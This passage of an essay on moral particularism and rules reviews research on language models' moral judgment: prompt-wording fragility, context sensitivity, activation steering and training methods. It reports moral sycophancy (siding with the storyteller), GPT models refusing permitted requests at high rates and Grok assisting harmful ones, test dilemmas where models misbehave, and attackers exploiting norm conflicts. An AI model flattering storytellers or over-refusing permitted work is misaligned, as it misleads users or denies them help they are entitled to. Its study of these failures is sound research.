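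If four judges with equally large random errors decide each case independently and average their answers, the mean squared error falls from 4 to 1. The rule is then better than the averaged judgment only if it goes wrong in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. But judges with the same training or culture tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging reduces the mean squared error only to 2.5, and the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

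Goldberg's psychologists show a similar pattern. Averaging the judgments of all twenty-nine raised the correlation with the diagnosis from 0.28 to 0.35, and replacing the average with a model of it brought no further improvement. Yet a simple formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. Averaging removed much of the psychologists' inconsistency but not the mistakes they shared.

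This matters for an AI system, which can easily answer the same question a hundred times. Suppose its mean squared error is also 4, and that half of this comes from chance variation between runs, while the other half comes from its training and is the same in every run. The correlation between the errors of two runs is then 0.5. Averaging four runs reduces the mean squared error to 2.5, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 2.02, but it cannot fall below 2. Asking repeatedly is therefore an easy alternative to imposing a rule, but most of the benefit comes from the first few runs. In this example, a rule that fails in fewer than 8 per cent of cases is better than any number of repetitions.

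A developer could instead make the system give the same answer every time. This would hide the chance variation without averaging it out, so the system's judgments would be perfectly stable but might be no more accurate than those from a single run. Combining different models would help more, provided that their training had not led them to make the same mistakes.

### What does not carry over to ethics

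Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, begin with the Pennsylvania parole board, which considers prisoners who have served half their maximum sentence. Researchers can find out whether a released prisoner committed another crime, but they can't find out in the same way whether he deserved to be released, or how much risk to other people his freedom was worth.

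Part of the argument for rules holds even when there is no outcome to check. We can estimate a judge's random error from how much her answers to the same case differ, without knowing any of the right answers. In the example, the squared difference between two independent answers to the same case would average 8, which is twice her mean squared error of 4. But to estimate p, the share of cases the rule gets wrong, we would need to know some of the right answers. Particularists and generalists disagree about p, so the studies of clinicians can't settle their dispute.

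Comparing answers also can't detect an error that is the same every time. If half of an AI system's error comes from its training, comparing its runs will reveal only the other half.

The studies also tested rules under favourable conditions. Dawes says that simple formulas work well when each feature points in the same direction whatever the other features are. In one experiment, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and shade. The value was given by the formula ij + jk + ik, so the effect of each feature depended on the others. Adding the features with equal weights still produced estimates that had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for people's estimates. Adding worked because a higher value on one feature never made an ellipse less valuable.

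Ross's duties always count in the same direction, but Dancy thinks that moral features often don't. If pleasure counted in favour of an act in half of all cases and against it in the other half, giving pleasure a fixed weight would be useless. A better rule could account for when the direction changes, but someone would have to discover that rule without outcomes to test it against. So the success of simple formulas should encourage people who already agree with Ross more than it should trouble people who agree with Dancy.

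Dawes recommends simple formulas even when nobody can measure the outcome, and one of his examples is partly moral. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a bullet that was better at stopping people from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each point. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet better than the existing one on all three, and everyone accepted it.

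This is a good way to make a decision, because it separates questions about bullets from questions about values. But the method doesn't show that equal weights were right. The city was lucky that one bullet was better than the old one in every respect. If a bullet had been more effective but also more dangerous to bystanders, someone would have had to decide how much a bystander's safety was worth, and no later measurement would have shown whether they were right.

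### When agreement is evidence

People have no outcomes to check their moral judgments against, so they mostly have to test those judgments against one another. Queloz counts this as one purpose of a system, which lets us ask whether a new claim fits what we already accept. He also mentions a warning from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, who thinks the real test of a scientific theory, however systematic, is whether it fits the observations. If moral convictions play the part of observations in ethics, as Ross thought, we need to know when agreement among them is evidence that they are true.

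Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question about what someone ought to do. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and neither answer is more likely beforehand. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that all are wrong is 0.4³, or 0.064. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.216 ÷ (0.216 + 0.064), or about 77 per cent.

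Agreement is evidence of truth only if the judgments are somewhat reliable and at least partly independent. If three people judged independently and each were right only half the time, their agreement would leave the probability that their judgment is true at 50 per cent. If each were right 40 per cent of the time, it would fall to 23 per cent, and we should believe the opposite of what they said. If two of them copied the third, who was right 60 per cent of the time, it would stay at 60 per cent. A moral realist therefore needs some reason to think that people's moral judgments are better than chance, and can't get it from their agreement alone.

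The same conditions apply when a judge's verdicts fit a set of principles. If she reached ninety-two verdicts without thinking about the principles, and they all fit, that is some evidence for both the verdicts and the principles. If she derived the verdicts from the principles, they were bound to fit, so the fit is no evidence for either.

Independent agreement is rarer than it looks. Cicero, Pufendorf and Hutcheson agreed about the promise to the highwayman. But Pufendorf had read Cicero, and Hutcheson had read both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if none had heard of the others. Agreement from a language model trained on all three adds very little evidence.

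## What studies of AI moral judgment show

Researchers who test AI judges have no list of correct moral answers to mark them against, so most use other people's opinions instead. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested how language models handle moral questions. In 52 (75 per cent), researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, which might come from paid online workers or experts. In 28 (41 per cent), they measured whether verdicts stayed consistent when they repeated a question or asked about a similar case. In just 10 (15 per cent), they asked whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within an acceptable range even if it didn't match a particular answer.

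Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to rely less on reference answers and more on assessments of reasonableness and consistency. They point out that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. A researcher who wants a single answer has to combine their opinions, and the combination can be inconsistent even if each person's opinions are consistent. Suppose three people agree that the traveller should pay the robber if, and only if, his promise counts and he can afford to pay. One thinks both conditions hold, so he should pay. Another thinks the promise counts but he can't afford it. The third thinks he can afford it but the promise doesn't count. Two of the three believe that the promise counts, two believe that he can afford to pay, and two believe that he shouldn't pay. If a researcher uses the majority view on each question as the reference answer, the answers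 contradict the rule that all three people accept.

A moral realist can accept this and still think the three people are looking for a right answer. But for a realist, reasonable people can be wrong. Cicero and Augustine were both reasonable, and at least one of them was wrong about coerced promises.

Snoswell and colleagues say a reasonable judge must also justify her verdicts and treat morally similar situations alike. A particularist would ask who decides which situations are morally similar, since a test that pairs the traveller with the woman who has a lunch date may penalize a model for rightly distinguishing them. Snoswell and colleagues add that a justification is valuable only if the judge would treat the same considerations as equally binding in similar cases, but Dancy thinks a promise can be a good reason in one case and no reason in the next. Snoswell and colleagues could reply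 that "similar" means similar in every respect that matters, which Dancy could accept. But then anyone scoring a model's consistency would first have to work out what matters in each case.

In nearly all the studies, researchers gave the models short cases with the unimportant details already removed. Snoswell and colleagues also complain that this is like doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then testing it on the rest. Particularists should have more sympathy with this complaint, because they think noticing what matters is most of what a good judge does.

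### When only the wording changes

A judge should at least give the same answer when someone rewords the question, and many models have failed to do so. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the two options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models were unreliable. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) mention a worse example in a *Nature* paper on how to test moral competence. Some models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or choose from a list, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed one of the co-authors.

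*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that the order and wording of cases also affect human moral judgments, and that it is unsettled whether the effects are larger in language models. Sharing this weakness with people makes the models less unusual, but it doesn't make their judgments more accurate.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, warn against treating this variation as ordinary error around a known right answer, because nobody has defined the right answer to moral questions. A realist would reply that opposite verdicts on the same facts can't both be true, whatever the right answer is. However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also vary the narrator's perspective and self-presentation, which sometimes changes more than the wording, since a man who describes what he did with obvious shame also tells the judge something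 about himself.

Training can make a model's moral judgments more stable, but it may not make them better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained on moral arguments that it had scored itself. Before the training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous dilemmas; afterwards, it did so in 6.6 per cent. The model also recognized ambiguity slightly more often after the training, so it hadn't become more stable simply by overlooking difficulties.

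The researchers also measured moral sycophancy, their term for a tendency to side with whoever is telling the story. A model shows it if it tells the man who missed his brother's wedding that he did nothing wrong, then hears the same events from the brother and agrees that the man wronged him. The original model scored 45.3 per cent on this measure, and the trained model scored 44.0. The training had made the model firmer but only slightly less likely to side with the storyteller.

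### When the facts change

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether LLMs' moral judgments change when a dilemma includes added context that is known to affect people's judgments. They started with 302 dilemmas, each offering a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break your promises". In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

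They then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, with help from a language model. A consequentialist variation states the benefits of breaking the rule, for instance that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. An emotional variation describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as the hostages' terrified screams heard on a recording. A relational variation replaces strangers with someone close, so the hostages become "your family". Not every variation made sense for every dilemma, and the final set had 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations.

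Sauter and Schirmer put these to 22 models in November 2025:

| Developer or family | Models |
|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Mistral, and models built on Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, OpenHermes 2.5, Zephyr 7B |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 4B and 8B |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM 7B, V3 and V3.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 |
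| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 |

Several of these models were already old, and developers have since replaced the best of them. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers from each model for every version of every dilemma, using three question formats, both orders of the options, and ten repetitions of each combination. Averaging over these answers removes much of the effect of wording.

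With no added context, 19 of the 22 models usually favoured keeping the rule. Adding context made nearly all of them more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the consequentialist variations had the largest effect and the relational ones the smallest. In twelve dilemmas about promises, for example, describing the benefits of breaking the promise made the models about 13 percentage points more likely, on average, to choose to break it. Initially stricter models shifted by about as much as the others. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to shift less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models tended to shift more.

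Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. The added context moved people's judgments in the same direction as the models', but the types of context ranked differently by size of effect. Relational variations moved people most, by 12 points, followed by emotional ones at about 10 and consequentialist ones at 8. The sample was mostly young and European, and the instructions told people to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured family and feeling over consequences.

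A model that agreed with people about the basic dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the added context as they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, in 65 per cent of the basic dilemmas. OpenHermes agreed in only 35 per cent, yet the consequentialist and emotional variations that changed people's judgments most also tended to change its judgments most (correlations of 0.52 and 0.61). GPT-5.1 agreed in 45 per cent, and its shifts were almost unrelated to people's. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank the models confidently. But if the general result holds, comparing verdicts with a reference answer, as three-quarters of the surveyed papers did, reveals little about how a model will respond when the circumstances change.

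None of this shows that the models are holists. Ross would also expect a judge to change her verdict on learning that breaking a rule would save more lives, because she would have a new reason and the old ones would count as before. To test whether a model gives a promise different weight in different circumstances, a researcher would need four versions of a case: one with a promise, one with a threat, one with both and one with neither. Suppose that adding a promise raises the chance that the model's answer is "pay" from 5 to 90 per cent when there is no threat, but only from 5 to 6 per cent when there is one. The threat has then changed the effect of the promise. Sauter and Schirmer changed one factor at a time, so, as they acknowledge, they couldn't study such interactions. Even if a study clearly found one, an atomist could still say that the model was responding to a freely made promise,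 rather than to promises in general.

Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to adjust this sensitivity. In Llama 3.1 8B, they recorded how internal activity differed between basic dilemmas and their variations, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the activity while the model answered made it more sensitive to context, and subtracting the average made it less sensitive. The model lost only 1 to 3 percentage points on tests of other abilities. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant might need a different kind. But turning sensitivity up or down can't by itself make a judge accurate, because she needs to respond to relevant details, such as the robber's knife, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as his accent.

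### Picking out what matters

The added detail in Sauter and Schirmer's variations was hard to miss. Two studies from Lazar's research group tested whether models can find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and the results have improved quickly. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary people and professional philosophers. In each of its two experiments, nearly 600 members of the public judged pairs of answers.

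On twelve standard cases, every model did at least as well as ordinary people. On twelve new cases with the relevant facts buried in other detail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than people at picking those facts out. (The philosophers did no better than anyone else, which may comfort McNaughton, who doubted that moral theory helps people see what is right.)

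In July 2026, some of the same researchers published a much larger test, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues 2026). They asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then repeated the request after adding an emotional story, some irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This suggests that the models weren't easily distracted, but it doesn't establish that the lists were right. The researchers relied on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on cases without distractions. They also measured similarity with a program that compares the meaning of texts, which might miss a small difference with a large moral effect, such as whether a promise was made freely.

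Some earlier pessimism about models' moral reasoning seems to have come from how their answers were graded. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for assessing moral analyses, and the best models met only 60 to 70 per cent of them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to ambiguous or incomplete criteria. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar reports that when he and a colleague asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done, scores rose as high as 89 per cent. He thinks current models can reason about a moral case described in text about as well as experts can. An AI system acting on its own, without a written case, would first have to notice that it was facing a moral question.

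### A test with two sides

A sound test needs some pairs of cases in which the verdict should stay the same and others in which it should change. A system that always told people to break their promises would pass every test of stability, because it would give the same advice about the robber and the friend at lunch, whatever the wording. A system that responded to every detail would take the knife into account, but its advice might also change with the robber's name.

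Haas and colleagues recommend that researchers vary both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details in each question. In an example that UAB Reporter gives from their work, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

It matters that researchers report separate results for pairs of cases where the verdict should stay the same and pairs where it should change. Suppose a test has a hundred pairs of each kind, with yes-or-no verdicts, and checks only whether the verdict changes. A system that always answers no gets all of the first kind right and all of the second kind wrong. A system that answers at random gets about half of each kind right. Both average about 50 per cent, but a developer would need to improve them in quite different ways.

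Sauter and Schirmer tested only relevant changes to the cases, and they list the lack of irrelevant changes as a limitation. If adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length also made models 4 points more willing to break a rule, a 10-point shift after a relevant change would be much less impressive. The July study tested only irrelevant changes, so a model that gave the same list of features for every case would pass it easily.

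The harder problem is deciding which changes are relevant. The traveller's case shows how much this depends on one's moral views. The table gives three views on whether a change to his case could affect whether he should pay.

| Change to the case | Smith: a coerced promise has some weight, depending on the circumstances | Dancy: the threat cancels the promise | A judge who treats all promises alike |
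|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery happened on a Tuesday, not a Monday | No | No | No |
| The robber was polite | Yes | No | No |
| The promised sum was £5, not £100,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody threatened the traveller | Yes | Yes | No |

A researcher who agreed with Smith would mark a model down for ignoring the robber's manners, and one who agreed with Dancy would mark it down for taking them into account. All three philosophers agree only about the day of the week, and only for the case as described. Little thinks the day could matter in a rich enough story, for example if the traveller had vowed never to handle money on a Tuesday.

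Sauter and Schirmer's variations raise the same difficulty, because the models that shifted least may have been better or worse judges than the others. Sauter and Schirmer told the language model that wrote the variations to keep the outcomes fixed and change only how prominent certain considerations were. A judge who reads about the screams on the recording therefore learns little she couldn't have guessed, since hostages are usually frightened. If she then becomes ten points more willing to kill the gang's leader, she may have grasped how bad the situation is, or she may have let a vivid sentence sway her. In the relational variation, many utilitarians would say it makes no difference whose family the hostages are, while most people feel sure that it does.

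In the July study, Kilov and colleagues added both plainly irrelevant details and features that might matter morally in other circumstances but didn't in the case at hand. Two experts checked a sample of these features and agreed almost completely. This is close to Dancy's view that a feature can be a reason in one case and not in another, and the researchers couldn't have chosen the features from a list of those that always matter. A generalist can reply that the experts were applying principles with conditions attached. Either way, someone had to make a moral judgment before the test could begin, even though the scoring was automatic.

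Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing changes that hardly anyone disputes. Lazar and two colleagues wrote sets of seven statements in which one feature increased steadily, making each statement's outcome more worth choosing than the last. A set might run from saving a few lives to saving many. The models' choices matched the intended order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then paired each statement with unrelated ones to test whether the models chose statements from the set more often as the feature increased. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this test of coherence, and a model without the usual later training scored 10 per cent.

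This is a fair test for the chosen features, and a particularist can accept that saving more lives is normally better. It would be a poor test for features that favour an act in some cases and count against it in others, such as money, since a larger bribe isn't a better reason to acquit someone. Where people disagree about which features are relevant, researchers could publish the models' answers and score them under different assumptions, such as Smith's and Dancy's. Readers could then see how much a model's score depends on the marker's moral views.

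### Rules, cases and reasons

Developers have to decide how to teach a model before philosophers agree. In practice they combine rules, examples of good and bad conduct, and explanations of why some conduct is better. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, leans towards rules. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the businesses that use the models, then the user's. The Spec also includes sample conversations and explains many of its rules.

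In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, though it keeps a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of killing large numbers of people. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder for a user to argue away, but notes that they can't anticipate every situation. It also worries that a model may learn more from a rule than its developer intended. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this does no good, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

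Both documents offer guides to a model's conduct rather than moral standards, so a company can use them without deciding whether true moral principles exist. Even a particularist could write firm rules about weapons because she didn't trust the model's judgment there, and a generalist could still leave much to the model's judgment because nobody has found the right principles yet.

Lazar favours judgment, arguing that AI agents will face too many kinds of situation for anyone to list in advance, so any set of rules will need interpreting. He, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali tested whether models can tell when a rule doesn't deserve obedience. They asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model would be right to refuse.

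OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. xAI's Grok distinguished between the cases just as poorly, but it erred toward helping and assisted with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling the cases apart. Lazar thinks the Model Spec probably explains the GPT results. That is plausible, but the companies' models differ in many other ways. Google has not published how it trains Gemini, and Lazar's impression is that its approach puts less weight on moral reasoning than Anthropic's does. If so, Gemini's good result counts a little against his explanation.

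*Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (Millière 2025) gives another reason to want more than trained responses. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless by rewarding the answers people prefer. Millière argues that this produces shallow habits, which attackers exploit by setting one norm against another, and that models cannot reliably notice such conflicts and reason through them. Ross thought that people need judgment when two real duties conflict. But a model that can reason about when to set a norm aside might also be persuaded by bad arguments to do so, which is one reason to keep some rules fixed.

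In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. One test used fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training a model on cases resembling the test improved its score, but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a rather different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

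These results are good evidence that lessons about why conduct is right can carry over to situations unlike those in training. They also show that a high score can mean very little if the training resembled the test. A generalist may be reminded of the judge who asked why threats cancel promises, and so was ready for the man who gave up a murder under threat. A particularist can answer that the model also learned from cases when it was trained to advise people about their dilemmas, and that nobody gave it a complete set of principles. Comparing training on the same varied cases with and without the reasons would help decide between these explanations.

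The experiments can't show which moral views are true, because the researchers had to decide beforehand what counted as misbehaviour. One model could be trained on careful explanations of why every promise counts, and another on equally careful explanations of why coerced promises don't. Both might apply their training to landlords, cup finals and cases nobody had thought of, but they would still give different answers about the traveller. The success of the training would be no reason to believe one model over the other.

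A realist might hope that the false view would be harder to teach, because it would clash with other things the model had learned. This hope assumes that truths about value support one another, which Queloz doubts. And a clash might show only that most writers disagree with the view, since a language model learns about morality largely from what people have written.
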